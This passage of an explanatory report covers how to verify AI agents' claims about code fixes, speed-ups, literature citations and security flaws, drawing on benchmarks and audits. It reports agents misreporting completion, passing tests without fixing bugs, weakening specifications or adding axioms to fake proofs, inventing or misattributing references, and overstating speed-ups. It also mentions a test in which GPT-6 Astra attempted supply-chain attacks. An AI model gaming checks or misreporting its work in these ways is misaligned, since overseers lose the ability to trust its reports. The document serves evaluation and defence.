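Yang and colleagues built a detector, FaithDetector, which gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the report, the log and instructions based on these patterns. On 2,356 claims, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The detector is a useful filter, but it can miss a bug that the log doesn't reveal. The sessions came from developers of public projects who chose to share their logs, so the results may differ inside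 companies.

### Tests that fail before the change and pass after it

A new test that also passes on the old code is no evidence that the patch did anything. The standard check is to run the new test on both versions. It should fail on the old code and pass on the new, and the existing tests should pass on both.

The test also has to fail on the old code for the right reason. Counting a crash from a missing library as a failure makes the patch look better than it is. A crash can also prevent tests from running on the new code. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a patch to Django, a framework for building websites, that broke a function Django's test program needs to start. Neither of the two requested tests ran, but the agent still reported a fix.

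Even a clean failure followed by a clean pass can mislead, as another of Gao's Django cases shows. Programs usually collect their output in a buffer and send it on in batches, and an operation called flush sends whatever is waiting. Django's command-line tools write through a wrapper around the real output. The bug was that calling flush on the wrapper didn't flush the real output. Django's official test for the fix has four steps:

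1. Write "Working..." through the wrapper.
2. Call flush on the wrapper.
3. Write "OK".
4. Check that something has flushed the real output.

An agent running Qwen3-Coder-30B left the wrapper's flush unchanged and instead made every write flush the real output. Writing "Working..." and "OK" therefore caused two flushes, and the test passed, although the call in step 2 still did nothing.

Gao told the patches apart with a small change to the test. The changed test writes something, clears the record of earlier flushes, calls flush, and checks that this call flushed the real output. Another test uses an output that supports writing but not flushing, because Django had always accepted such outputs.

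| Version | Official test | Flush after clearing the record | Output without flush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Official fix | Passes | Passes | Works |
| Qwen's patch | Passes | Fails | Crashes |
| Patch by another model, Devstral | Passes | Passes | Works |

Qwen's patch leaves the bug in place and adds a new one, but it gives the same results in the official test as the correct patches, including the failure on the original code. Nobody could use those results alone to tell the patches apart. Gao also found that the official test passes on the correct patches even when step 2 is missing, apparently because Python flushes an output when discarding it.

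The study is narrow. Its main experiments use two small models and cover 118 repair attempts on 31 tasks, which Gao selected for their relevance to the question. Gao wrote many of the follow-up tests after examining the patches. The flush case is one patch for one issue, so it shows that this kind of error happens but not how often.

### Who writes the tests

Larger models also rely too much on their own tests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 requests based on the histories of 140 Python projects. The agents could write and run any tests they liked. Hidden tests written by the projects' developers determined whether each request was done, and the agents never learned the results.

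Working from the developers' code, the agents completed about 95% of single requests. They completed 51% of the chains. That drop looks dramatic, but small failure rates add up over a long chain. If each request succeeds 95% of the time independently, the chance of 20 successes in a row is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%,

and the agents got through 39% of the chains without a single failure or a broken earlier test. The more worrying result is what followed a mistake. Agents declared a request done when their own tests passed, even if those tests missed an error, and the next request then failed about twice as often. Some of that is because the requests that follow a failure tend to be harder, but the same requests went better when the agents started from the developers' code.

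Asking another agent to review the code would not have helped much. When the agents were shown finished code and asked whether it was correct, they were right 53% of the time. Some accepted most of the wrong code, and others rejected about half of the correct code. Telling agents only that verification had failed, and giving them one chance to repair the work, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. For claim (B), these results are a good reason to have somebody other than the agent write the test for issue 218, preferably before the agent starts.

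Independent tests can still give wrong results. SWE-Bench Pro is a set of coding tasks that AI companies use to compare models, with tests taken from real projects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, which concluded that about 30% were broken. Some tests rejected correct patches because they required details that the instructions never mentioned. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete patches. The original developers had written many of these tests to check one particular change, so a different solution to the same problem could fail them.

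Tests that the agent can see are weaker evidence than hidden ones. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build complete AI agents from written requirements, with two example cases to practise on. Products that scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples averaged 9.9 on six hidden cases. Some drop was inevitable, because the hidden cases deliberately covered requirements that the examples left out. But those requirements were all in the written instructions, and anyone who judged the products by the examples would have accepted ones that mostly didn't meet them.

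### "Breaks nothing"

The usual evidence that a code change "breaks nothing" is that the project's existing tests still pass, but these cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. A more thorough check runs the old and new versions on many inputs and lists every input for which the results differ.

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for 30 merged patches that agents had written to make programs faster. The results differed between versions for 24 of them. In ten cases the difference was intended or harmless, but in the other 14 the patch changed the program's behavior in a way its description didn't mention. One patch introduced a faster search that could no longer find certain keys if the user had added them in descending order. Another let a user who had exceeded a usage limit back in when more than 1,024 users were active. The patches' own tests included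 none of these inputs.

The group could do the same for issue 218 by running both versions on all its past uploads. If a clinic has ever sent a corrected file under an old name, the list of differences will include it. Anyone with the files can recompute the list, but someone who knows what the service is for has to decide which differences are wanted. An empty list would mean only that both versions give the same results on past uploads, and they may still differ on future ones.

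Problems can also surface long after a merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged patches by agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for people's patches in the same projects. The patches that later needed fixing looked almost the same as the others when they were merged.

### Whether a patch is worth merging

A project's maintainers decide what goes into it, and they look at more than test results. In an experiment published in March 2026, four maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. An automated grader had already run hidden tests on the patches.

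The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. The researchers therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an agent with a 34% rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points below the automated grader's, and they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. They rejected some for poor style and others for failing to solve the problem or breaking other code.

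The researchers gave several caveats. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and try again. The maintainers couldn't use their projects' usual automated checks. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. So the result is weak evidence about what current agents can do, but good evidence that code can pass the tests without deserving a merge.

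Newer figures come from maintainers' real decisions on GitHub, where a contributor proposes a change through a pull request and the maintainers can merge or close it. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 pull requests by agents with 1,130 by people, all meant to improve performance and all from before July 2026. Projects merged 54.4% of the agents' pull requests and 73.3% of the people's.

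Such rates are a poor measure of quality, though, because the decision depends heavily on who submits the change. Qi and colleagues found that projects which had merged at most 40% of agents' earlier pull requests accepted 33% of their performance fixes, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. The tests and measurements that came with a fix made no detectable difference. In one project, the agent Devin proposed deleting two lines of code. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the request after eight days. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines, and another contributor approved the deletion within seven minutes.

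Maintainers would reject about a third of the human patches that their own projects once accepted, so the same change can get opposite verdicts. Whether a patch is worth merging is a judgment about style, maintenance and the project's purpose, and the reader has to trust whoever makes it.

### Proofs that a program meets its specification

The strongest available evidence that a code change "breaks nothing" is a mathematical proof about the program. Somebody writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Somebody then proves that the program satisfies it for every possible input, and a computer checks the proof, as with the Lean proofs in mathematics.

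Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, give an example from a program that keeps a ledger of bank accounts. For every account a and every ledger L,

if exists(a, L) = false, then balance(a, create(a, L)) = 0.

In words, a newly created account has a balance of zero.

A terrible program could easily satisfy this specification. If creating an account erased every other account in the ledger, the new account would still start at zero and the proof would go through. Preventing that requires another specification, that the other balances stay the same. The number of specifications therefore grows quickly. Vero, a set of 43 test projects for AI agents, has 2,705 specifications for 743 functions.

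Agents have become much better at supplying the hints that a proof checker needs to verify code. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and DafnyBench is a set of 782 Dafny programs with some of these hints removed. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best model in the original study restored enough hints to verify about 68% of the programs, and that a later model managed about 89%. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.7% for a system that keeps revising its work in response to the checker's errors.

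Supplying hints for a finished program is easier than writing and proving a whole project. In Vero, a project counts as solved only if the agent writes every function and proves every specification. In August 2026 the best agent solved 27 of the 43 projects, and ten were not solved by any agent. Most failures were in specifications that involve several parts of a program. Newer models would probably do better.

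An agent under pressure to produce a proof may also cheat. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so an agent could add the statement it was supposed to prove as an axiom. Vero's grader rejects such proofs. It also starts from a fresh copy of the project and adds only the parts the agent was allowed to write, so the agent can't weaken a specification and then prove the weaker one. Anyone who receives a proof from an agent should take the same two precautions.

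Errors in the specification are harder to guard against. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct in the language SPARK. The code that derives encryption keys had a transposition error and still passed every proof. Another component was correct for only one of the settings it was meant to support. In both cases the proofs were valid, but the specifications didn't capture what the software was for.

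Checking can catch some of these errors. Vero lets agents prove that a specification is impossible to satisfy, or that the project's own reference code violates it. These proofs exposed several mistakes that human reviewers had missed. However, a specification can still describe the wrong program even if it is consistent and satisfiable.

The group would face this with issue 218. A natural specification is that, for every sequence of uploads, the summary counts each patient number exactly once. An agent could write a program that does this and prove it. But if two clinics both have a patient number 17, the program will count two people as one, and the proof will still be valid. Someone who knows how the clinics number their patients has to read the specification and notice the problem. The main practical benefit of the proof is that this person can read one sentence instead of the whole program,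 which is much less work. Anyone relying on the proof still has to trust that person's understanding of the clinics.

### "Twice as fast"

Claims about speed are a separate kind, because ordinary tests check what a program produces and ignore how long it takes. If the old version needs time T₁ for some job and the new version needs T₂, the speed-up is

r = T₁ / T₂,

so "twice as fast" means r = 2. A checker can measure this directly, given both versions, the job and a description of the machine.

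Running times can vary for reasons unrelated to the code change. Qi and colleagues cite earlier research in which the order of linking a program's parts, or the amount of text in the computer's settings, changed running times enough to turn a speed-up into a slowdown. On rented cloud machines, another team could detect a 10% slowdown only by running both versions on the same machine in random order. A checker should therefore alternate between the versions and repeat the runs many times. If the old version ran only in the morning and the new one only in the afternoon, the difference in their times would also reflect how busy the machine was.

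Whether a patch is faster depends just as much on the workload. One patch that Qi and colleagues tested was 9% slower than the old code on a list of four items, the size used in the patch's own test, but 4.8 times as fast on 600 items. A claim that a patch is "faster" is therefore true or false only for a stated size, much as the 12.4% in claim (A) was right only for a stated group of patients.

Qi and colleagues reran two sets of patches written by agents. The first set was patches that projects had rejected and whose descriptions included a measurement. They counted a claim as reproduced if the measured improvement was at least half the claimed one, so a patch with a claimed twofold improvement needed at least a 1.5-fold improvement. Of the 23 patches they could run, six met this standard. The second set was the 30 merged patches, which they ran 12 times at each of three sizes. Of these,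 18 delivered an improvement, three improved less than claimed, and nine gave no significant gain or were slower.

The two sets of patches were selected and measured differently, so the results don't show that maintainers can spot the good ones. For 16 of the 23 rejected patches, the AI agent that ran the experiment also had to invent the job, and its choice may have been unfair to the patch. The merged patches were mostly small, and small gains easily vanish. But in both samples, a single run of the program would have cast doubt on many of the claimed speed-ups.

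The tests that came with the merged patches often couldn't detect whether the patch had worked. In 17 of the 28 cases where they would run on the old code, they passed there too. Some of that is reasonable, since a speed-up should leave a program's results unchanged. But speed tests can have the same problem. One agent added a test that allowed 100 milliseconds for a job the old code did in 0.041 milliseconds, so the code could become 2,000 times slower and still pass.

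People are not much more careful than agents. Peng and colleagues found that about four in five performance pull requests, whether by agents or people, described some validation, but only about half of those gave a performance figure. The rest relied on other evidence, such as an argument that the new code should be faster or a statement that the tests passed. An agent could easily do better by delivering a script that alternates between running the old and new code on a named job and prints the ratio of their running times. Qi and colleagues' simpler method needed one container and at most half an hour per patch.

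## Literature claims: sources, quotations and summaries

Claim (C), "Three earlier trials found the same effect", depends on documents that other people wrote. Nobody can rerun anything to check it, so somebody has to find the papers and read them. Suppose the group asks the agent for its sources and gets references to trials by Adams, Brandt and Costa, which are as invented as the rest of the example. If the group then repeats (C) in a paper of its own, it relies on seven things:

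| What has to hold | Artifact | Can software decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| The three papers exist | An identifier such as a DOI, a permanent code that publishers register for each article | Mostly, but a person should look at the failures |
| The authors, titles and years are right | The matching database record | Mostly |
| No journal has retracted or corrected the papers | The identifier and the date of the lookup | Yes, for notices that a database lists |
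| Quoted words occur where the agent says | An archived copy, and the exact passage with its page or section | Yes, if it can get the text |
| The passage supports the sentence | The same passage | It can only give an opinion |
| The agent chose its sources fairly | A log of its searches and of the papers it rejected | It can repeat the searches but not settle whether the choices were fair |
| The summary holds for the whole literature | A full review with stated rules | No |

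It is easy to check whether a paper has been retracted, but the result can change, and a paper can be wrong for years before its journal acts.

### Invented references

Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many of these citations reach the scientific literature, using 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on three preprint servers and in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. Searches for each title in two scholarly databases matched 95.1% of the references. After a language model removed items that weren't academic papers and repaired badly extracted titles, 1.54% remained unmatched, though some of these were in Google Scholar.

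Some references had no match even before language models existed, because of typing errors and obscure publications. Zhao and colleagues therefore counted only the excess over the earlier rate. They estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued. This is a sensible way to estimate a total, but it doesn't identify which references are invented. When bioRxiv preprints were later published in journals, 85.3% of their invented references remained.

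An audit in *The Lancet* identified 4,046 invented references in PubMed Central over more than three years, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026). That is far fewer than the 8,140 that Zhao and colleagues estimate for August 2025 alone. The *Lancet* team could check only references with an identifier, about 97 million of 126 million, and an invented paper often has none. According to Practical Neurology, the team estimated how many of the references it found were really invented, but not how many it had missed. Its total is probably much too low, but the trend is still informative. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports a rate of one in 277 papers for the first seven weeks of 2026, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023.

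Counts for conference papers also depend on the definition of an invented citation. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that the company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference on machine learning, and its staff confirmed 100 invented citations in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) found that roughly one in twenty papers from the same conference had at least two citations that were likely invented. They also counted real titles with substantially wrong author lists, and relied on software.

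Software that checks references raises many false alarms, so conferences that act on its results have people check them first. The chairs of the 2026 ACL conference on language technology did this before rejecting over 100 papers they had already accepted. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 suspicious references in papers on computing education and confirmed that 30 were invented.

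Badalova and Mayr tested five free reference-checking tools on 104 references, 33 of which were invented or had other problems. RefChecker, built by Russinovich and colleagues, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. The most cautious tool flagged 20 good references and missed 15 bad ones. The references came from only three documents, and some errors arose when the tools extracted references from PDF files. An agent can avoid these extraction errors by delivering each reference as a database record with its identifier.

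### Working links and exact quotations

Agents often cite web pages, which have no DOI. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten systems, most of them from 2025, and found that between 5% and 18% were dead. They looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy showed that the page had once existed and had since disappeared, which is called link rot. They counted links with no archived copy as invented, and these made up 3% to 13% of all links, though a few of those pages may have existed without being archived. In a further test, three models that could check their own links and replace the bad ones reduced dead links to under 1%.

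A working link can still lead to a page with different facts. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes a report that said the UK competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. The report cited the regulator's page, which dates the closure to 3 November. Another report gave the correct price for a company takeover but cited a page that had never existed. An invented source is therefore a reason to look for a real one, not proof that the claim is false.

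A program that has the text can easily search it for quoted words, as long as it ignores line breaks and hyphens. But an exact quotation can still mislead. Suppose Costa's paper reads: "Symptom scores were lower in the treated group, but the difference was within the range expected by chance." An agent that quotes only the first eight words quotes them correctly but omits that the difference could be due to chance. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) checked word-for-word extracts that two research systems had taken from web pages, and found that 3.8% of one system's extracts and 6.4% of the other's lacked context they needed. The agent should therefore include the sentences around a quotation too.

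### Attribution, precision and recall

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, define a statement as attributable to a source if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to this source, …" followed by the statement. The source doesn't have to be correct. The statement has to make sense on its own, so "He was 25 years old" must first become "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released." A passage with Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date supports this statement without stating his age.

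Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two citation scores. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts towards precision if the statement's citations together support all of it and no single citation does.

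Suppose the agent expands (C) into a paragraph of five sentences with six citations:

| Sentence | Citations and what they support | Sentence supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated patients had lower symptom scores in Adams's trial. | Adams: all of it | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The treatment helped both adults and children. | Adams: adults only. Brandt: children only | Yes | 2 of 2 |
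| Brandt's trial lasted a year. | Brandt: all of it. Costa: nothing | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Costa's trial found the same effect and no serious side effects. | Costa: the side effects only | No | 0 of 1 |
| The benefit is well established. | None | No | – |

The scores are

recall = 3/5 = 60%, precision = 4/6 ≈ 67%.

Both scores treat every sentence alike, but (C) depends on the fourth, which fails. If the agent deleted the useless citation of Costa from the third sentence, precision would rise to 80%, but the paragraph would still be wrong about Costa's result.

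### How often agents' citations support their sentences

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had people score four AI search engines. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the engines' sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Those products are now out of date, but later systems have not clearly done better. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2025) reports that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across AI search engines and deep research agents, which search the web at length and write a cited report.

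Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on questions from a pool of 130. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic. But the share of citations whose page supported the claim ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A language model did the judging, after people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts. The share of supported citations fell as searches got longer, from 79% with two tool calls to 17% with 150 for GPT-5.4, and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

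Part of the shortfall may come from the method. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a citation could fail on a sentence it was never meant to support. Newer models may also do better.

Hirsch and colleagues traced the origin of citation errors in three open-source systems in which several agents pass notes to one another until a lead agent assembles the report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the citation errors in the final reports began with the lead agent. In about 31% of the lead agent's errors, its notes didn't support what it wrote. In the rest, the notes did support it, but the agent had relied on a note it didn't cite or had left out some or all of the citations. Agents that summarized one document at a time made few mistakes. Much of the evidence a reader needs is therefore in the system at some point but is lost before the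 final report. The obvious remedy is for the agent that reads a source passage to attach it to the note, and for the system to keep it attached.

### Tracing sentences to passages

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that this loss is now the main obstacle to using agents' research. An agent writes a report in minutes, and the reader then spends far longer working out which passage supports which sentence. They propose four measures:

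- Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete recorded path back to their sources.
- Provenance soundness is the share of citations whose source really does imply the claim, according to a score with a set threshold.
- Contradiction transparency is the number of conflicts between sources that the report mentions, divided by the number that exist.
- Audit effort is the average time in minutes that an expert needs to verify a claim, given the path and the sources.

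The third measure is the share of conflicts between results that the agent's paragraph mentions, which precision and recall leave out. If Costa's result conflicts with both Adams's and Brandt's, and the paragraph mentions neither conflict, it scores 0 out of 2. But somebody has to find every conflict before calculating the score, which takes much of the reading that the measure is supposed to save.

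The argument about tracing is convincing, although Rasheed and colleagues offer no timings of actual readers. Their definition of auditable research is less convincing because it requires checking to take much less effort than producing the work, which gets harder to satisfy as agents get faster. A fairer comparison is with the time readers would need to find the evidence themselves. Audit effort is probably the most useful of the four measures. They suggest estimating it by counting the steps and sources in a claim's path, but one source may be a 300-page document, and a page number would save that reader more time than a shorter path.

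### Changing pages and paywalls

The agent should save a dated copy of every page it cites, preferably in a public archive, because a hash can't recover the old text if the page changes.

Paywalls may also prevent a checking program from opening the source. In one of Rao and colleagues' tests, websites blocked the automated checker from opening between 6.6% and 17% of the links, depending on the model. Most of these links were to academic publishers' sites, and nearly all worked in a real browser. Automatic checks are therefore likely to fail on journal articles, which are the sources (C) needs.

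Such a failure should count as "not checked", and *CompareDR* (2026), a test of research agents, has a separate label for it. Copyright may prevent the group from publishing its copies of the three papers, but the group can still publish their identifiers and hashes and a short quotation from each, so that anyone with a subscription can check them.

### Whether anyone has looked properly

Even if all three trials had found the effect, (C) would mislead readers if seven others had found nothing. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) object to citation checks for this reason. A source can support a sentence and still be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. To judge the selection, a reader needs to know what the agent searched for, which papers it rejected and why.

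No search can prove a claim of absence, such as "No earlier trial included children." The agent should instead report the search and its result, such as "On 3 December 2026, this query returned 214 records in PubMed, and none described a trial in children." A checker can then run the query and read the records.

Systematic reviews, which try to collect all the studies on a question, work this way. Before they search, the reviewers fix the question and the rules for including studies. They search several databases and report the queries, dates and number of results. Usually two people screen the records separately, and a chart shows how many they excluded at each stage.

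In practice, these searches often can't be repeated. In a 2024 paper, the librarian Melissa Rethlefsen and colleagues tried to rerun 453 database searches from 100 systematic reviews. Only 47 searches came within 10% of the original number of results. Many reviews had left out details such as the exact query. Databases also add and relabel records, so even a fully reported search can return different results a year later. An agent could easily report its searches better, since it can save every query and the full list of results.

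A repeatable search may still miss relevant studies. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, summarizes a test in which the researcher René Bekkers checked fifteen AI literature search tools against a list of 48 known replications of research on charitable giving. The best tool found about a third of them, and all fifteen together found half. If only one relevant study exists and a search has a one in three chance of finding it, the agent will wrongly report "none" two times out of three. Replications in one field may be unusually hard to find, but the group can run the same kind of test on its own question by checking whether the agent's search finds trials the group already knows about.

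### When readers disagree about support

Every figure for how often citations support their sentences depends on a judgement of what "support" means. Trained people agree fairly well when the texts are short. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators gave the same yes-or-no answer 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the material, and Liu and colleagues' annotators agreed on more than 82% of their judgements. Two annotators working for Hirsch and colleagues chose among six labels and reached a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

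Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, found much more disagreement. Human judges read a sentence and a passage and decided whether the passage gave the sentence full, partial or no support. The language model GPT-4o chose the same label as the judge in 56% of cases, or 72% when the judge could see the model's label first. Another person then reread 537 of the pairs on which the two had differed, and agreed with the first judge on 31% to 37% of them and with GPT-4o on about half. These figures apply only to disputed cases, but they show that the human label was often a poor standard for grading the model. Some judges had overlooked a supporting sentence in the middle of a passage, and others had apparently relied on what they already knew.

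Experts make such mistakes too. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from research reports in their own fields, and hid some claims with known answers among them. The specialists got 60.8% of these right. They then ruled on challenges from AI checkers, which had to give evidence whenever they disagreed with the current answer. After four rounds, accuracy reached 90.9%. People seem to be better at settling a specific dispute than at checking a long list alone.

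Models may also accept claims that the citations don't fully support. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims and agreed with a language model 75% of the time on whether a single citation supported its claim. Agreement rose to 81% without one system's claims, many of which were hard to interpret. The researchers also judged whether all the citations together fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements on this question, the model had accepted a claim that the researcher rejected.

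Clearer sentences would therefore remove some of the disagreement. If Costa's treated patients scored 3% lower, with p = 0.4, one reader might accept that as "the same effect" because the direction matches, and another might reject it because the difference could easily be chance. They would have much less to argue about if the agent had stated the 3% and the p-value.

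## Security findings: demonstrated flaws and claims of safety

Claim (D) is "The upload parser has a flaw that an outsider can trigger." Suppose the agent also delivers a 90-byte file that makes the parser crash. Anyone with the code can run the parser on that file, so this single witness proves that something is wrong. But people who hear about a security flaw usually assume several more things, and each needs its own evidence:

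1. The flaw exists. The crashing file proves this.
2. An outsider can reach it. Someone can test this by uploading the file to a copy of the service, as a stranger would.
3. An attacker can exploit it, for example to read patients' records. A demonstration on an isolated copy proves this, but failed attempts don't disprove it.
4. It is severe. This is a judgment about how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do.
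5. Nobody knew about it before. The group can search public lists of known flaws, but attackers seldom publish what they find.
6. The patch removes it. The group can run the file on the patched parser, but a slightly different file may still cause a crash.

### What a crashing file establishes

Many security flaws are memory errors. A program in a language such as C can write past the end of a block of memory, or keep using a block after freeing it, and often still finish normally. To expose these errors, the checker rebuilds the program with a memory-error detector such as AddressSanitizer, which adds guard zones around blocks of memory and tests each access. At the first invalid access, the program stops and prints the kind of error, the line of code and the calls that led there.

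The agent should therefore prove that the flaw exists by providing the file, the exact code version, the build instructions and the detector's output, so that anyone can repeat the run.

That run doesn't show that an outsider can reach the flaw. Testers usually pass the file straight to the parser through a small test program. In the real service, the upload page might reject such a short file, or accept files only from clinic staff who have logged in. The run also doesn't show how severe the flaw is, because the detector stops the program both for reading one byte too many, which may be harmless, and for an error that lets an attacker take over the machine.

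*CyberGym* (2025) is a benchmark that tests AI agents on 1,507 known flaws from 188 projects. An agent gets a description of a flaw and the code from before the fix, and has to produce an input that reproduces the flaw. Agents sometimes trigger a different flaw, so a real crash doesn't prove that the agent reproduced the one described. Running the input on the fixed code as well helps to catch this, because an input for the right flaw should no longer cause a crash there.

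*CyberGym-E2E* (2026) tests whether agents can find, trigger and patch 920 flaws in 139 projects, and supplies containers so that others can repeat every step of the scoring. *ExploitGym* (2026) covers the third claim on the list. Each of its 898 cases gives the agent an input that triggers a known flaw, which the agent must turn into a working attack, in some cases despite modern systems' defences. Current models can often do this too. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, another public test.

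### Judging severity

A flaw in curl shows that a working demonstration can fall far short of establishing a severity rating. curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars and other devices. In October 2026 the project fixed a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. Daniel Stenberg, the project's founder, describes the flaw on his blog, where *curl on OSS-Scanner* covers later reports. The report of this flaw included a Docker image that reproduces the problem, so anyone can check that the flaw exists.

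The attack works only if the victim uploads a file of roughly the right size to the attacker's server and the program's memory is laid out in a pattern that varies between systems. An attempt would most likely just crash curl. The project therefore rated the flaw HIGH, not CRITICAL. The image can confirm that the attack works on one system, but it can't be used to compute how often the conditions hold elsewhere.

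Many organisations rate severity with CVSS, a formula that turns answers to a fixed set of questions into a score from 0 to 10. Anyone can recompute the score from the answers, but some answers are themselves judgments, such as how complex an attack would be. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the curl project basically doesn't believe in CVSS. The project instead chooses one of four severity levels, often by comparing a flaw with recent ones.

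### How the AI Cyber Challenge scored its evidence

In August 2025 DARPA, a US military research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams' systems searched real open-source programs for flaws, most of which the organisers had planted, and tried to repair them. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give the points for each kind of submission:

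| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A patch | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether an alert from another tool is valid | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle linking the submissions about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

Early submissions earned the most. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, the organisers then multiplied the total for each program by an accuracy factor. If r is the share of submissions that were right, the examples that Zhang and colleagues give fit

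1 − (1 − r)⁴.

A system that was wrong half the time lost only about 6% of its points, and one that was wrong 60% of the time lost 13%.

The organisers could check a triggering input by running it. They tested each patch against the triggering inputs from all the teams, which catches a patch that blocks only its own team's example. *PatchIsland* (2026) adds that people reviewed the patches afterwards, because a patch that stops the crash and passes the program's tests may still be incorrect. Two of the teams had patch accuracies of 31.7% and 23.3%, and one of them would have placed second without the resulting penalty.

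Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists together found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43. Zhang and colleagues count 63 flaws in the programs used for scoring. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. According to CyberScoop, they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C programs.

The scores are a poor measure of how well each system found flaws. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability, because several rival systems stalled or crashed during the final. One team submitted more than 1,200 inputs that triggered the same flaw, so counting inputs instead of flaws can greatly inflate the total.

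### Unfounded reports to curl

The competition's organisers could reject a bad triggering input by running it, but volunteers who maintain open-source software often have to read pages of prose before they can reject a bad report. The curl project started offering rewards for security reports in 2019, and over seven years it confirmed 87 flaws and paid over $100,000. In *The pressure* and earlier posts, Stenberg describes how AI-written reports of invented flaws overwhelmed the programme. The share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025.

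The project tried several remedies. LWN reports that the project asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before reporters stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. It also moved its reports from the HackerOne platform to GitHub, but moved them back in March because GitHub lacked features the project needed.

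The bad reports then nearly disappeared, although the number of reports rose. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities back at about 15–16% in April. Soon the project was getting more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and nearly all of them involved AI. Ending the rewards probably removed a reason to send junk, but it can't explain the increase in good reports, which is probably due more to better models. Stenberg notes that reports now often include a good reproducer, a file or program that triggers the problem. Making one used to be a hard part of a reporter's work.

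The volume of vulnerability reports alone was exhausting, and the maintainers took none in July. A reproducer saves them some work because they can run it before reading the argument, but they still have to decide whether the behaviour it triggers is a vulnerability.

### Real bugs and real vulnerabilities

Anthropic runs one of the largest programmes that use AI to find flaws in open-source software. Anthropic gives these totals up to 2 November 2026:

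| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 (94.2%) |
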